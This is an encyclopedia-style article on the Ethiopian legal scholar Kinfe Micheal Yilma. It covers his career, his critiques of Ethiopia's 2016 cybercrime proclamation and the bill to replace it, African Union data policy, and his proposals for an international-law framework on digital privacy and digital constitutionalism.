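# Kinfe Micheal Yilma, Ethiopian scholar of internet, privacy and AI law

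## Education, university posts and advisory roles since 2009

Kinfe Micheal Yilma is an Ethiopian legal scholar who writes on internet law, privacy and AI governance. He has been a senior lecturer at the University of Leeds School of Law since 2024. He previously worked at Addis Ababa University, where he took his first degree and later rose from lecturer to associate professor. Oxford University Press published his *Privacy and the Role of International Law in the Digital Age* in 2023. Palgrave published *The Content Governance Dilemma*, which he wrote with three co-authors, the same year. Routledge published his third book, *The Global Governance of AI*, by the end of 2025, with a copyright date of 2026.

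Most public information about Yilma's career comes from Yilma himself, mainly from his University of Leeds staff profile, *Dr Kinfe Yilma*, which he wrote in the first person and which at least one other site has copied. He presumably also supplied the author notes printed with his journal articles. These notes are more useful for dates because each shows which post he held at a known time.

His name appears in several forms. He signed his articles in the *Mizan Law Review*, an Ethiopian journal, as Kinfe Micheal Yilma, and uses Kinfe Yilma at Leeds and for Routledge. The University of Melbourne catalogued his doctoral thesis, *Reimagining international law of privacy in the digital age* (2019), under Kinfe Yilma Desta. Ethiopians do not usually have family names. A person's given name is followed by the father's and then the grandfather's, which many people omit. Desta is therefore probably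 his grandfather's name, and "Kinfe Micheal" looks like a compound given name that he now shortens. The first two forms belong to the same person, since the same ORCID number, a permanent code for a researcher, appears on *Cybercrime Lawmaking and Human Rights in Ethiopia* (2021), by Kinfe Micheal Yilma of Addis Ababa, and on *Follies of Ethiopia's Data Protection Legislation* (2025), by Kinfe Yilma of Leeds. The thesis is consistent with a 2016 author note in which he described himself as a doctoral candidate at Melbourne.

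Some pages still place him at Addis Ababa University. Publishers keep the affiliation an author had when an article came out, so Cambridge University Press lists him there on its page for *On Disinformation, Elections and Ethiopian Law*, which it put online in September 2021. The Digital Constitutionalism Network, an academic network to which he belongs, has only partly updated its entry, *Kinfe Yilma*. The heading is "Assistant Professor, Addis Ababa University", but below it are a Leeds email address and a biography that dates his move to 2024.

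### The kinds of law he works on

Much of Yilma's writing and advice concerns proclamations, which are laws passed by Ethiopia's federal parliament. They outrank regulations, which the Council of Ministers makes. In *Some Remarks on Ethiopia's New Cybercrime Legislation* (2016), Yilma pointed out a practical effect of this ranking. A 2013 proclamation allowed the Information Network Security Agency (INSA, the country's main cybersecurity agency, since renamed an Administration) to carry out certain forensic investigations of computers without a warrant. A 2014 regulation then required a court order, but this added protection could not be relied on because the proclamation prevails where the two conflict.

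Data protection law governs how organisations may collect, use and share information about people. Yilma describes it as a bureaucratic regime with two aims that support each other: to let personal data move for legitimate purposes such as international trade, and to keep that movement from unduly infringing the right to privacy. An independent authority with power over both public bodies and companies normally supervises it. The German state of Hesse passed the first such law in 1970. Ethiopia's parliament adopted its own, Proclamation No. 1321/2024, on 4 April 2024.

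Soft law consists of declarations, guidelines and resolutions that guide conduct but do not bind as treaties do. The African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework is an example. *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework*, a brief from the Uganda-based policy organisation CIPESA, calls it an authoritative reference for governments but notes that it does not bind member states. Treaties bind only the states that join them. Of the eight countries surveyed in *Privacy and personal data protection in Africa* (Finlay, Yilma and colleagues, 2021), only Togo had at the time ratified the Malabo Convention, the African Union's 2014 treaty on electronic transactions, personal data protection and cybercrime.

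### From Addis Ababa to Leeds

Yilma received his first law degree (LLB) from Addis Ababa University in July 2009, with great distinction, and began teaching at the law school of Hawassa University, in southern Ethiopia, that September. He gives both dates in *Short Biography*, an undated note from about 2013 on the website of ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. He received a master's degree in information and communication technology law (LLM) from the University of Oslo in December 2012. He also mentions studying internet privacy, identity, and systems of trust and reputation at the Oxford Internet Institute. This was perhaps a short course, since he claims no degree from it and leaves it out of his later biographies.

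His second LLM, in international law, came from Brunel University in London. He gives no year for it. It is not in the ICANN note, but he had it by September 2015, when he and Abraha published *The Internet and Regulatory Responses in Ethiopia*, so he must have finished it between about 2013 and 2015. By then he had left Hawassa and was working as an independent consultant and researcher. His doctoral work would later combine the subjects of his two LLMs.

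Yilma joined the Addis Ababa University faculty as a lecturer at some point between September 2015 and December 2016. The author note to his 2016 article on the cybercrime law lists him as a lecturer there on study leave and as a doctoral candidate and teaching fellow at Melbourne Law School. He therefore held the Melbourne fellowship while he was a research student. His recent biographies list it after his associate professorship at Addis Ababa, which could suggest that he went to Australia as an established academic.

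The University of Melbourne's record dates the thesis to 2019. The thesis is about how international law should respond to threats to digital privacy that cross borders and come from companies as well as states. The record also lists Andrew Kenyon, Megan Richardson and John Tobin as "ed.", but they were presumably his supervisors, since theses don't have editors.

He was an assistant professor at Addis Ababa by 16 May 2020, the earliest firm date for the rank, when the newspaper *Addis Fortune* printed his opinion article on the government's hurried drafting of internet laws (Yilma, 2020). He still held the rank when he wrote *African Union's data policy framework and data protection in Africa*. That article must date from between February 2022, when the African Union endorsed the framework, and early 2023, when he expected his Oxford book to appear. The author note for the 2023 Palgrave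 book also lists him as an assistant professor. He was therefore most likely promoted to associate professor of law and technology in 2023 or 2024, shortly before he left, although author notes can be some months out of date.

The date of his Cambridge MPhil in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms is the least certain of all. The degree is missing from both of those author notes, but this proves little because one lists no degrees and the other lists only the doctorate. He lists the MPhil in his University of Leeds profile, which he wrote while still completing the Routledge book, so he had it by 2025 at the latest. It is not clear whether he studied for it while employed at Addis Ababa.

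### Teaching and academic networks

He wrote in his note for the article on the African Union's framework that he taught privacy and data protection law, cybersecurity law and law reform at Addis Ababa. His note for *The Content Governance Dilemma* lists his research and teaching fields as information technology law, human rights and law reform. Neither note gives titles or dates for particular courses.

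Ethiopia had no general data protection statute until April 2024, the year Kinfe moved to Leeds. For nearly all of his time at Addis Ababa, he therefore taught the subject when the country had only drafts, scattered provisions and a constitutional right to privacy. This may help to explain why both descriptions include law reform alongside the technical subjects, and why so much of his Ethiopian writing deals with how bills are written. In 2020 he edited a volume on the same theme, *The Internet and Policy Responses in Ethiopia*, and opened it with a chapter on the country's internet lawmaking.

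At Leeds he contributes to the modules Cyber Law, Media Law and Foundations of Law, and to a course on legal research skills. He is also the law school's ethics lead. The university lists him as a member of its research group on technology, governance and intellectual property law, its Centre for Law and Social Justice and its Centre for Business Law and Practice.

Outside the university, he is a member of the Society of Legal Scholars. His own profile also describes him as a founding member of two research networks. The Platform Governance Research Network brings together people who study how online platforms set and enforce rules. The Digital Constitutionalism Network is named after the idea that constitutional principles should limit state and private power in the digital world, which runs through his work on privacy. That network's page on him confirms that he is a member, but not that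 he helped found it.

### Advisory work

In the same profile, Yilma says he has been an "expert advisor and consultant" for the African Union Commission, the Union's secretariat; the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet; the Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD), a bloc of states in and around the Horn of Africa; Internews, which supports independent media; Data4Change, a non-profit that works with civil society groups on data projects; and the governments of Lesotho and Ethiopia. He describes the subjects only as "various law and technology themes" and gives no dates or titles.

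As part of his work for Internews, Yilma wrote *Network Disruptions and the Law in Ethiopia*, a legal guide to the internet and telephone shutdowns that the government had repeatedly ordered. The organisation published it in July 2021. He cites the guide in *Cybercrime Lawmaking and Human Rights in Ethiopia*, where he also addresses the main legal question, whether the shutdowns had a basis in law. Ethiopia's Attorney General had told the United Nations that the 2013 proclamation on INSA empowered the agency to act against threats to national security, and therefore to cut access. Yilma answered that the proclamation neither states nor implies such a power, and that the shutdowns had no clear legal basis.

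Kinfe also gave an earlier account of his work with the Ethiopian government. In the ICANN note of about 2013, he wrote that he had recently started to advise the communications ministry on legal matters. He did not name a bill. Several internet laws were in draft in those years, including bills on electronic signatures and electronic transactions, but nothing ties him to a particular one. It is also unclear whether "Ethiopia" in the later list means only this ministry.

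He listed IGAD among his past clients before the Routledge book came out. After its publication, during a visit to Addis Ababa in December 2025 and January 2026, he met the director of IGAD's peace and security division, who invited him to write a policy brief on AI and security in the member states, according to the University of Leeds' *Dr Kinfe Yilma visits Addis Ababa to address the governance of AI*. This invitation is separate from the earlier work, for which the source is his profile.

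So do the roles for the African Union Commission, the Internet Society, Data4Change and the government of Lesotho. There is no particular reason to doubt them, and consultants' reports often stay unpublished. The lack of detail matters most for the Commission, which developed the Data Policy Framework. Yilma later judged that the framework would add little to data protection in Africa, but without a date or subject for his advice, readers cannot tell whether he had seen its development from inside.

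He also wrote the Ethiopian chapter, about fifty pages long, in the survey by Finlay and colleagues, which a coalition for internet rights in Africa published in May 2021 with support from the German development agency GIZ. The chapters followed a common research template. They examined each country's international commitments, existing privacy rules and data protection law or bill, and assessed these against the coalition's declaration of internet rights and principles such as participation and accountability. The Ethiopian chapter assessed a draft proclamation of April 2020. The survey found the draft broadly in line with the declaration but weak on safeguards for people under surveillance, who would have no guaranteed way to challenge the surveillance or learn about it afterwards. It also found that the drafters had not consulted everyone with a stake in the law.

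He has also worked on Ethiopian bills less formally. His co-author in 2015, Halefom Hailu Abraha, was then a deputy director of legal and policy affairs at INSA. Yilma criticised the cybercrime bill in the newspaper *The Reporter* in 2016, while parliament was considering it. In December 2020 he presented his analysis of a proposed replacement at a Lawyers for Human Rights – Ethiopia workshop in Addis Ababa. On his visit five years later, he gave the Ethiopian AI Institute comments on its draft AI legislation. INSA, whose search powers he had criticised in print, asked him for expert input on a planned online safety law and a national cybersecurity roadmap, and he accepted.

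## Ethiopian cybercrime law and African Union data policy

Yilma began writing about Ethiopian internet law when there was very little of it. The country's first cybercrime rules were four provisions in the Criminal Code of 2004. They punished hacking, damaging data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a computer until it stops working) and helping others commit these crimes. In *Developments in cybercrime law and practice in Ethiopia* (2014), Yilma called the rules slightly outdated and recommended a unified cybercrime regime.

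Yilma and Abraha explained the gaps in more detail a year later. The Code did not cover newer offences. It had no rules of its own on electronic evidence, so investigators had to rely on a criminal procedure code from 1961. It also did not provide for cooperation with other countries, although many attacks cross borders. Courts had hardly used the rules, and Yilma later found only one publicly reported judgment under them, against a man who had broken into a former business partner's email account.

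The 2015 survey also covered telecoms, privacy, electronic commerce and online media. It corrected a widespread report that a 2012 telecom fraud law had banned Skype. The authors read the law as punishing people who provided telephone calls over the internet without authorisation, and customers who knowingly or carelessly used their services, but not as banning private calls between computers, which a 2002 law had forbidden. They conceded that the wording was unclear and asked parliament to rewrite it.

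More generally, they complained that government offices drafted laws without coordinating. For example, two electronic commerce bills both covered the validity of electronic records, but neither covered tax or which country's courts would hear a dispute. A draft data protection act had been pending since May 2009.

They were more positive about a cybercrime bill that INSA's lawyers had drafted in 2013. It defined its technical terms, added rules on evidence and mostly punished only deliberate acts. Abraha worked for INSA at the time, so the assessment was not entirely independent.

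### The Computer Crime Proclamation of 2016

The Ministry of Justice rewrote INSA's bill, and parliament adopted it in June 2016 as *Proclamation No. 958/2016*. The proclamation replaced the cybercrime rules in Ethiopia's Criminal Code and added offences of illegal interception, computer-related forgery and fraud, and identity theft. It also criminalised some kinds of content, including sexual images of children, threats, defamation, unsolicited advertising and material that "incites violence, chaos or conflict among people".

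Under Ethiopia's cybercrime law, unauthorised access to a computer carries up to three years in prison, or five to ten years if the target is critical infrastructure. The main attacks on computers and data carry 15 to 25 years if the country is in a state of emergency or the target holds top-secret military or diplomatic data. Online defamation carries up to three years. Internet companies are criminally liable for some kinds of illegal content if they fail to act once they know about it or once an administrative authority notifies them, which it can do without a court order.

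The law also gave investigators new powers. Service providers must keep traffic data, which shows the origin, destination, time and length of a communication but not its content. Investigators can intercept communications with a court warrant if the Attorney General agrees that they can't readily get the information another way. In urgent cases involving critical infrastructure, the Attorney General can authorise interception without a warrant but must explain the decision to the president of the Federal High Court within 48 hours. INSA can also obtain a warrant for "sudden searches" of computers to prevent a crime.

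Yilma published two articles about the law in *The Reporter*: "Troubling aspects of Ethiopia's cybercrime bill" on 16 April 2016, and "Ethiopia's new cybercrime legislation: Government heard but only partially" on 11 June. His comment in the *Mizan Law Review* that December explains that the bill had let INSA carry out sudden searches without a warrant, and that the government added a warrant requirement to the final law after critics objected. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that promotes free expression and privacy in the technology sector, considers the power broad even with a warrant.

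Yilma objected to several provisions that survived. Investigators with a warrant for one computer can extend the search to others connected to it, whose owners may never find out. A court can order someone to hand over data without first hearing from them. Once prosecutors have proved the "basic facts" of a case, the court can also shift the burden of proof to the accused. In Yilma's example, hackers secretly take over a person's computer and use it in an attack. If prosecutors traced the attack to that computer, its innocent owner would have to prove that someone else was responsible. This is his most serious objection, because it concerns the presumption of innocence and the people most at risk are those least able to explain what their computers did.

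His criticism of the duty to report crimes is less convincing. Service providers must tell INSA and the police when they learn of a cybercrime or illegal content on their systems, and Yilma feared that they would monitor all their users to avoid punishment. But the duty applies only to a provider that already knows about the crime, so a provider might just as well decide not to look. Yilma also could not identify a penalty for failing to report.

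Two of the points Yilma added in 2021 depend on whether one reads the English or the Amharic text. He called the court's role symbolic because the English text seems to let it decide only who will carry out surveillance. He acknowledged in a footnote that the Amharic text, which prevails when the two conflict, gives the court a clearer role. This weakens his objection considerably. The Amharic text is worse on data retention. The English requires providers to keep traffic data for one year, but the Amharic requires at least one year, so they may keep it indefinitely.

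The 2021 article is also confusing about sudden searches, because Yilma notes that the final law requires a warrant but then criticises the power for lacking any court oversight. In 2016 he had written that the power "would have been" more intrusive than similar ones in other laws, which fits the abandoned draft, but in 2021 he changed this to "is". The criticism still applies to INSA's older power to conduct forensic investigations without a warrant.

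Article 19, a London-based organisation that defends free expression, went further in its 2016 legal analysis, *Ethiopia*, than Yilma had that year. He had concentrated on searches, evidence and fair trials, whereas Article 19 wanted parliament to rewrite the basic hacking offences as well. It objected that these offences required neither dishonest intent nor serious harm and allowed no public interest defence. A bank employee who took a screenshot of suspicious payments to officials and a journalist who used it could both go to prison.

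Some of Article 19's criticisms do not apply to the law that parliament passed. The organisation worked from an English translation of a different version, which lacked the enacted law's warrant requirement for sudden searches and its clause protecting human rights. But its complaint that there was no upper limit on data retention still applies if Yilma is right about the Amharic text.

Yilma and Article 19 also disagreed about what a cybercrime law should cover. Article 19 thought that such laws should contain no content offences except those on child sexual abuse material. Yilma regretted in 2016 that the Proclamation did not also criminalise racist and xenophobic content. By 2021 he had moved closer to Article 19 on speech, arguing that the incitement offence was too vague, that defamation should not be a crime and that harsh sentences would encourage self-censorship. But he still regretted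 the lack of an offence for racist content, and did not explain how a new offence would avoid the vagueness he criticised in the incitement offence.

### The bill to replace the law

After a change of government in 2018, Ethiopia began to revise laws that the authorities had used against critics. The Media Law Working Group, made up of volunteers under an advisory council to the Attorney General, was assigned to rewrite the cybercrime law. Its chairman told Yilma in a 2019 interview that the members were journalists, lawyers, scholars and government representatives.

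In his 2021 article, Yilma examined the December 2020 version of the bill. He thought it corrected most of the human rights problems in the 2016 law. It put the burden of proof back on prosecutors, reduced many sentences and required the Attorney General to publish annual figures on surveillance in cybercrime cases. It would also have set up a committee to hear complaints about unlawful surveillance, with members from INSA, the judiciary, the national human rights commission and civil society. The bill left the duty to report, the court's role in approving surveillance and the data retention period largely unchanged.

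He mainly criticised the bill for trying to do too much. It criminalised inciting genocide, crimes against humanity or terrorism through a computer, but he pointed out that other Ethiopian laws already covered such incitement by any means. He asked where parliament would stop if it had to rewrite every offence for the internet. He welcomed a new offence of publishing intimate images without consent, but was less keen on the additional clauses requiring officials and courts to respect human rights, since the 2016 law already had one.

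The most important addition was a set of rules for shutting down the internet and for blocking or filtering websites. Yilma had written in 2016 that no known procedure governed blocking. The government told the state telecom company to block a site, and the site's owner had no way to challenge the decision. The Council of Europe's *Status regarding Budapest Convention*, a page on Ethiopia's cybercrime law, cites him for this description. The communications ministry also commissioned a study of online content rules, with Yilma as lead investigator.

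He therefore supported legal limits on shutdowns, but not in a cybercrime law, which in his view should define crimes and set out how to investigate and prosecute them. Rules on shutdowns could instead go into the new code of criminal procedure, the law governing INSA or a separate statute.

This is a reasonable point about drafting, but the bill was a chance to put some limits on shutdowns. By the time he wrote, the government had cut off most of Tigray for more than eight months during a war there. His criticism of the rules themselves is stronger. The bill appeared to require a court order, yet it also referred to decisions by INSA, "any other government body" and even the telecom companies. It did not make clear whether companies had to warn the public before a shutdown or only inform them afterwards, when it would be too late to stop it. It also did not say whether ordinary users could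 challenge a shutdown in court. Yilma wanted a judge to approve every shutdown in advance, except in emergencies. In those cases, a court would review the shutdown soon afterwards, for example within 48 hours.

He had similar doubts about the surveillance committee. The Attorney General would choose its members and decide how long they served, although the same office led cybercrime investigations. Yilma preferred a permanent body under the judiciary, or at least a right to appeal to a court.

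### Who took part, and what happened to the bill

Yilma also thought that too few people had helped shape the bill. He argued that a law needs procedural legitimacy, meaning that people should be able to accept how it was made as well as what it contains. The Working Group held a workshop in August 2019, and an official note claimed that it had consulted the "relevant" stakeholders. By Yilma's account, though, local and international civil society groups drove most of the real consultation. He mentioned a panel at an internet freedom conference in September 2019 and a December 2020 workshop where he presented his own analysis. The pandemic kept attendance at that workshop low.

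He wanted computer scientists, software engineers and criminologists to take part too. He also questioned why a media law group was writing a cybercrime law when other groups were revising criminal law and procedure. His evidence shows that there was little official consultation, but not how a wider process would have changed the bill. He did link the bill's poorly designed surveillance committee to the lack of outside expertise.

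Yilma advised amending the 2016 law instead of replacing it, because a short bill would have a better chance of passing quickly. Parliament adopted the Working Group's media bill in 2021, but he called the cybercrime bill's future uncertain. It was still a draft in 2024, when Jemberie and Guinchard compared it with the 2016 law in *Assessing Ethiopia's Readiness to Combat Computer-focused Crimes*. They call it the 2019 draft, but it seems to be an earlier version of the bill that Yilma examined. Both versions, for instance, would have cut the maximum sentence for unauthorised access from three years to two and raised the maximum fine from 50,000 to 60,000 birr.

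Jemberie and Guinchard are much more positive about the 2016 law, which they call a strong step forward. They assess only its rules on attacks on computers and data, leaving aside the content offences and investigative powers that worried Yilma. They make a good case within those limits. The law stopped punishing people who accessed a system or deleted data by mistake. It covered employees who exceeded the access their employers had given them, and it made illegal interception a general offence for the first time. They say that nobody had commented on this part of the law, but Article 19 had asked parliament to rewrite it completely.

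Jemberie and Guinchard had their own reasons for rejecting the draft, which would have created overlaps between the offences of interfering with data and interfering with systems, and made sentences less proportionate to the harm done. Yilma connected shorter sentences with freedom of expression, but they saw little justification for shortening them and considered prison a good deterrent. They still reached much the same practical conclusion as Yilma, that Ethiopia should keep the 2016 law and correct its faults.

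### The African Union's role

According to Jemberie and Guinchard, Ethiopia's 2016 cybercrime law was influenced by the Malabo Convention and by the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, although Ethiopia had joined neither. Yilma wrote that the law's rule on extending a search from one computer to another came from both treaties. In 2016 he recommended that Ethiopia join the Budapest Convention because it would help the country cooperate with others on investigations. He wrote that ratifying the Malabo Convention was "also worth considering".

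He was even more sceptical of the African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework. In his article on the framework, he concluded that it would add little to data protection in Africa and predicted that states would ignore it, as they had the Malabo Convention. There are good grounds for his conclusion, since the convention already contains the usual principles of data protection, such as collecting data for a specific purpose and keeping it accurate and secure, and requires each member to set up an independent authority. The framework is not binding, so it cannot strengthen those obligations. It may still be useful on matters that the convention barely addresses, such as how African countries can share data for trade. "In Search for a Role", an article Yilma published in 2023, covers the African Union's part in digital policy more broadly.

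The record on ratification mostly supports his view of the Malabo Convention. It took effect only on 8 June 2023, almost nine years after the African Union adopted it. By then, the required 15 of the Union's 55 members had ratified it. Ethiopia had still not done so when Jemberie and Guinchard wrote in 2024.

But "ignored" is too strong a word, at least for Ethiopia, which borrowed rules from the convention, including one that Yilma criticised, without joining it.

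His prediction about the framework is harder to test, because states cannot ratify it. Several have passed data protection laws since it appeared, including Nigeria and Somalia in 2023 and Malawi and Cameroon in 2024, but this does not show that the framework influenced them. The African Union has continued to issue such guidance, including an AI strategy in 2024.

Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law is weak evidence against his argument, because the country had begun drafting such a law long before the framework appeared. The law also put the Ethiopian Communications Authority, which already regulated telecom companies, in charge of enforcement instead of creating a separate data protection authority. The word "follies" in the title of Yilma's 2025 article suggests he was unimpressed with the law.

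## Privacy in international law and digital constitutionalism

Yilma's main proposal for how international law should protect privacy from foreign states and companies would not bind governments. He developed it in his doctoral thesis and expanded it in *Privacy and the Role of International Law in the Digital Age* (2023). He doubted that the African Union's data policy would achieve much, partly because it also did not bind governments.

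He thinks national law alone cannot protect privacy. An intelligence agency can monitor people in other countries, who often have less legal protection than citizens of its own country. New Zealand, for example, allows some surveillance of foreigners without a judge's warrant. Internet companies hold data on billions of people but answer to the law of only one or a few states. Regional human rights systems help some of those people, but the African system is short of resources and the Asia-Pacific region has no comparable system.

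### Two attempts to update the right to privacy

The first of the thesis's two case studies is internet bills of rights, documents in which states, companies or civil society groups list rights and limits on power online. An early example is the 1996 Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace, which the American activist John Perry Barlow wrote to protest a law that restricted online speech. By 2014 the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà knew of at least 87 such proposals. A few became law, including Brazil's Marco Civil of 2014, but most are campaign documents.

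Many of these documents divide privacy into more specific rights, such as the right to use encryption, to remain anonymous or to be free from surveillance. Some of these rights came from court rulings. In 2008, for instance, Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems, which several internet bills of rights later adopted.

The second case study is a debate at the United Nations. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed mass surveillance by American and British intelligence. The UN General Assembly responded with a resolution on "the right to privacy in the digital age", the first of a series. The Human Rights Council, a UN body of elected member states, passed its own resolutions and in 2015 created the post of special rapporteur on privacy, an independent expert who reports to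 it. The resolutions have gradually covered encryption and the role of companies in more detail, but they are soft law.

Yilma considered three roles that each initiative might play. It could solve the problem by itself (a "freestanding" role), influence laws, courts and companies (a "contributory" role) or set the direction for later reform (a "catalytic" role). He found the first two negligible and the third more promising.

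Yilma argued that internet bills of rights tend to follow a scandal and then fade. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, called for an online Magna Carta in 2014. The call led in 2019 to the Contract for the Web, which has nine principles for governments, companies and citizens, but by 2025 Yilma thought it had lost prominence. The UN resolutions have more political support, but they are mostly based on the assumption that international law is already adequate and that the fault lies in national laws and practices.

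In the book he added a third initiative, Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which countries outside Europe can join.

### Gaps in the existing law

The main global rule on privacy is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966. It prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. Yilma finds this too vague. Article 17 does not list the grounds on which a state may restrict the right, as the articles on religion, speech and assembly do.

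The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, has not made up for this. It sometimes asks only whether an interference was arbitrary or unlawful, and at other times applies a three-part test of legality, legitimate aim and necessity. It has 18 part-time members who meet for twelve weeks a year, and its decisions on complaints are not binding. When Yilma finished his thesis, 172 states had joined the treaty, but only 116, not including the United States, had accepted the complaints procedure.

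The United States and the Committee also disagree about whether Article 17 protects people abroad. A state must respect the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States says a person must meet both conditions, which would leave most foreign targets of surveillance unprotected. The Committee considers either one sufficient. Finally, the treaty imposes duties only on states, so it affects companies only if a state regulates them.

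Yilma traces these weaknesses to Cold War compromises and to the drafters' lack of interest in privacy, since they copied the article almost word for word from the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. There is less evidence for the second cause. The drafters considered a list of permitted restrictions, but most preferred to leave the matter to each state, which looks more like a decision than an oversight. Yilma fairly replies that they accepted such lists for other rights.

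Global data protection law has similar gaps. The UN took up the subject at a conference in Tehran in 1968, but Western governments wanted to focus on the risks of new technology, while the Soviet bloc and many developing countries stressed its economic benefits. The General Assembly did not adopt its guidelines on computerised personal data until 1990. They are not binding, have no monitoring body and are now out of date.

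Convention 108 binds its members but lets them exempt data processing for national security, the official purpose of much of the surveillance that Snowden disclosed. An updated version narrows this exemption without removing it.

### Rival proposals and his own

Some scholars see no need for new rules. Anja Seibert-Fohr, a former member of the Human Rights Committee, has argued that the Committee can apply the existing right to new technology through interpretation, and that the real gaps are in national law. Yilma answers that the Committee has not developed much case law on digital privacy because it has too little time and power. That is a good argument for strengthening the Committee, but it does not show that the text of the right needs a supplement.

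Others want a treaty. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian data protection scholar, proposes extending Convention 108 beyond Europe and requiring new members to also accept the Human Rights Committee's complaints procedure. Yilma objects that the Committee can apply only its own treaty, and that few countries outside the Council of Europe have joined the convention. Aram Sinnreich, a communication scholar, suggested negotiating minimum privacy standards at the World Trade Organization, which has said that internet privacy is outside its remit.

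Yilma's general objection is that powerful states would not agree to a strong treaty. His best evidence is the UN's attempt to write a treaty on business and human rights. In 2014, the Human Rights Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to begin work on it. The United States and Britain voted against. An early paper proposed direct obligations on companies, but the drafters dropped them after opposition from states and business. The text was still unfinished in 2025.

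Eliza Watt, a British legal scholar, wants a treaty on surveillance despite the political difficulties. In a review of her 2021 book *State Sponsored Cyber Surveillance*, Lubin (2024) quotes her admission that such proposals have met "a frosty reception". But Watt fears that without a treaty, mass surveillance will become an irreversible norm, and Yilma's approach does little to prevent that. In the meantime, Lubin would look to customary law, general legal principles and the ethics of intelligence work. Yilma had considered custom and general principles in his thesis and concluded that they mostly repeat existing standards.

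Other proposals would create new institutions. Paul De Hert and Vagelis Papakonstantinou, who work on European data protection law, proposed a UN agency modelled on the World Intellectual Property Organization. Yilma points out that creating the agency would itself require a treaty and that it probably could not offer remedies to individuals.

His own proposal has two parts. The first is a soft-law instrument, preferably a General Assembly declaration, to supplement Article 17. It would separate privacy from reputation, which the article also covers, and list specific privacy rights and permitted restrictions on them. It would also confirm that states owe duties to people abroad, require independent oversight of surveillance and set out what companies should do. The second part is a permanent forum where governments, companies, civil society groups and others would discuss new threats to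 privacy and look for agreement.

Reviews of *Privacy and the Role of International Law in the Digital Age* appear to be scarce. *Choice*, an American review magazine for academic libraries, praised it in a single line as "a great think piece about drafting international law on digital privacy".

Some of Yilma's objections to other proposals also apply to his own. He rejected a model law for national parliaments partly because it would not be binding, but his declaration would not be binding either. He rejected a new agency partly because it could not offer remedies, which his forum could not do either. He also thinks the Committee's view on people abroad has failed to settle the matter partly because it is not binding, but the United States could reject a declaration for the same reason.

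His partial answer is that a declaration adopted by governments would carry more political weight than the opinion of 18 experts, and would clarify a treaty that most of the world has already joined. The African Union's framework lacked such broad treaty support, since far fewer states had accepted the Malabo Convention.

### Encryption as a test

Suppose a government orders a messaging company based abroad to weaken its encryption. Article 17 protects "correspondence", which should include digital messages, but does not mention encryption. The government could argue that its order is neither arbitrary nor unlawful, and that it has no obligations to users outside its territory. The company would have no direct duty under the treaty to resist the order.

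Many internet bills of rights would give those users an express right to encrypt their messages, but no way to enforce it. Even so, Yilma sees the idea's influence in the UN resolutions, including one that the Human Rights Council passed in October 2023, and in a 2019 declaration on freedom of expression by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

His declaration would presumably go further by naming the use of encryption as part of the right to privacy and defining when a state could interfere with it. It would also cover users abroad and describe the company's responsibilities. If governments and companies still disagreed, they could take the matter to the forum, but users would have no new court to turn to if the government went ahead anyway.

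In a similar case, *Podchasov v Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights later found unanimously that Russia had violated the right to privacy by requiring internet companies to help decrypt messages. Lubin notes that the judges relied on their earlier surveillance cases. The judgment supports Seibert-Fohr's view that interpretation can keep an old right up to date, and it protected encryption more strongly than a declaration could. However, this required a court with binding powers, which the UN human rights system lacks. Russia had also left the European Convention on Human Rights by then, so even a binding judgment was unlikely to change much there.

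### Digital constitutionalism and its critics

Internet bills of rights are also the basis of much writing on digital constitutionalism, the idea of constitutional limits on power online. Yilma applied this idea to social media in *The Content Governance Dilemma* (2023), written with Edoardo Celeste, Nicola Palladino and Dennis Redeker. The dilemma is that social media companies have great power over speech if they write their own rules, but may have to help governments censor people if they follow local law instead. The four authors looked to internet bills of rights for guidance on a common standard.

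In *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, Yilma (2025) set out to defend the concept against scholars who had begun to attack it as a whole. He first divided the literature into four phases. In the first, around 2000, writers such as Brian Fitzgerald argued that law should limit the power of those who design software, but they did not use the term "digital constitutionalism". Nicolas Suzor began the second phase when he introduced the term in a 2010 thesis on virtual communities. He was mainly concerned with holding technology companies to the rule of law.

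The third phase followed Snowden's disclosures. In 2015 Lex Gill and colleagues at Harvard applied the term to the whole range of internet bills of rights, and so to limits on states as well as companies. Celeste later described digital constitutionalism as an "ideology". In the fourth phase, scholars extended the term to European Union laws, court rulings against platforms and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. Yilma thinks this goes too far because such measures are at most results of the movement. He acknowledges that the phases overlap, and they are probably more useful as four meanings of the term than as four periods.

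The critics object to the word "constitutionalism". Róisín Costello argued in 2023 that it requires structural limits on power, binding rules, clear and non-arbitrary enforcement, and respect for fundamental rights. In her view, company policies meet only the last requirement, so calling them constitutional gives users false reassurance. Jane Pereira and Clara Iglesias Keller warned that the label could legitimise the concentration of power in technology companies. Petros Terzis complained that digital constitutionalism had become a "theory of everything".

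Yilma replies that digital constitutionalism is a "discourse", meaning a continuing discussion of rights and power, rather than a settled theory or an ideology. It is unfinished, involves many kinds of participants, and works by persuasion and gradual change. Its supporters use constitutional language to express an aspiration, so he thinks it is a mistake to ask whether their documents already meet the standards of a constitution. He also cites a survey by Redeker and colleagues in which civil society groups had written more than two-thirds of the documents.

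This is a good answer to anyone who treats the movement as a creation of the technology industry. But by Yilma's own account, this view fits Costello better than the other critics, since Terzis also wrote about European regulation, and Pereira and Keller discussed Brazil's Marco Civil. The answer also does not solve the problem of legitimacy. Yilma excludes the Oversight Board from digital constitutionalism but still counts Meta's Statement of Rights and Responsibilities as a kind of bill of rights, although Costello had criticised both. A company can benefit from constitutional language even if campaigners use it more often. Yilma recommends taking such company documents "with a grain of salt", and so largely accepts the critics' warning.

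He accepts even more of their argument about binding rules. He writes that one "cannot dispute" that the initiatives lack key elements of constitutionalism. National laws such as Brazil's are an exception, but he calls them a small part of the movement. He therefore concedes that most of the documents are not binding and disputes only whether this matters.

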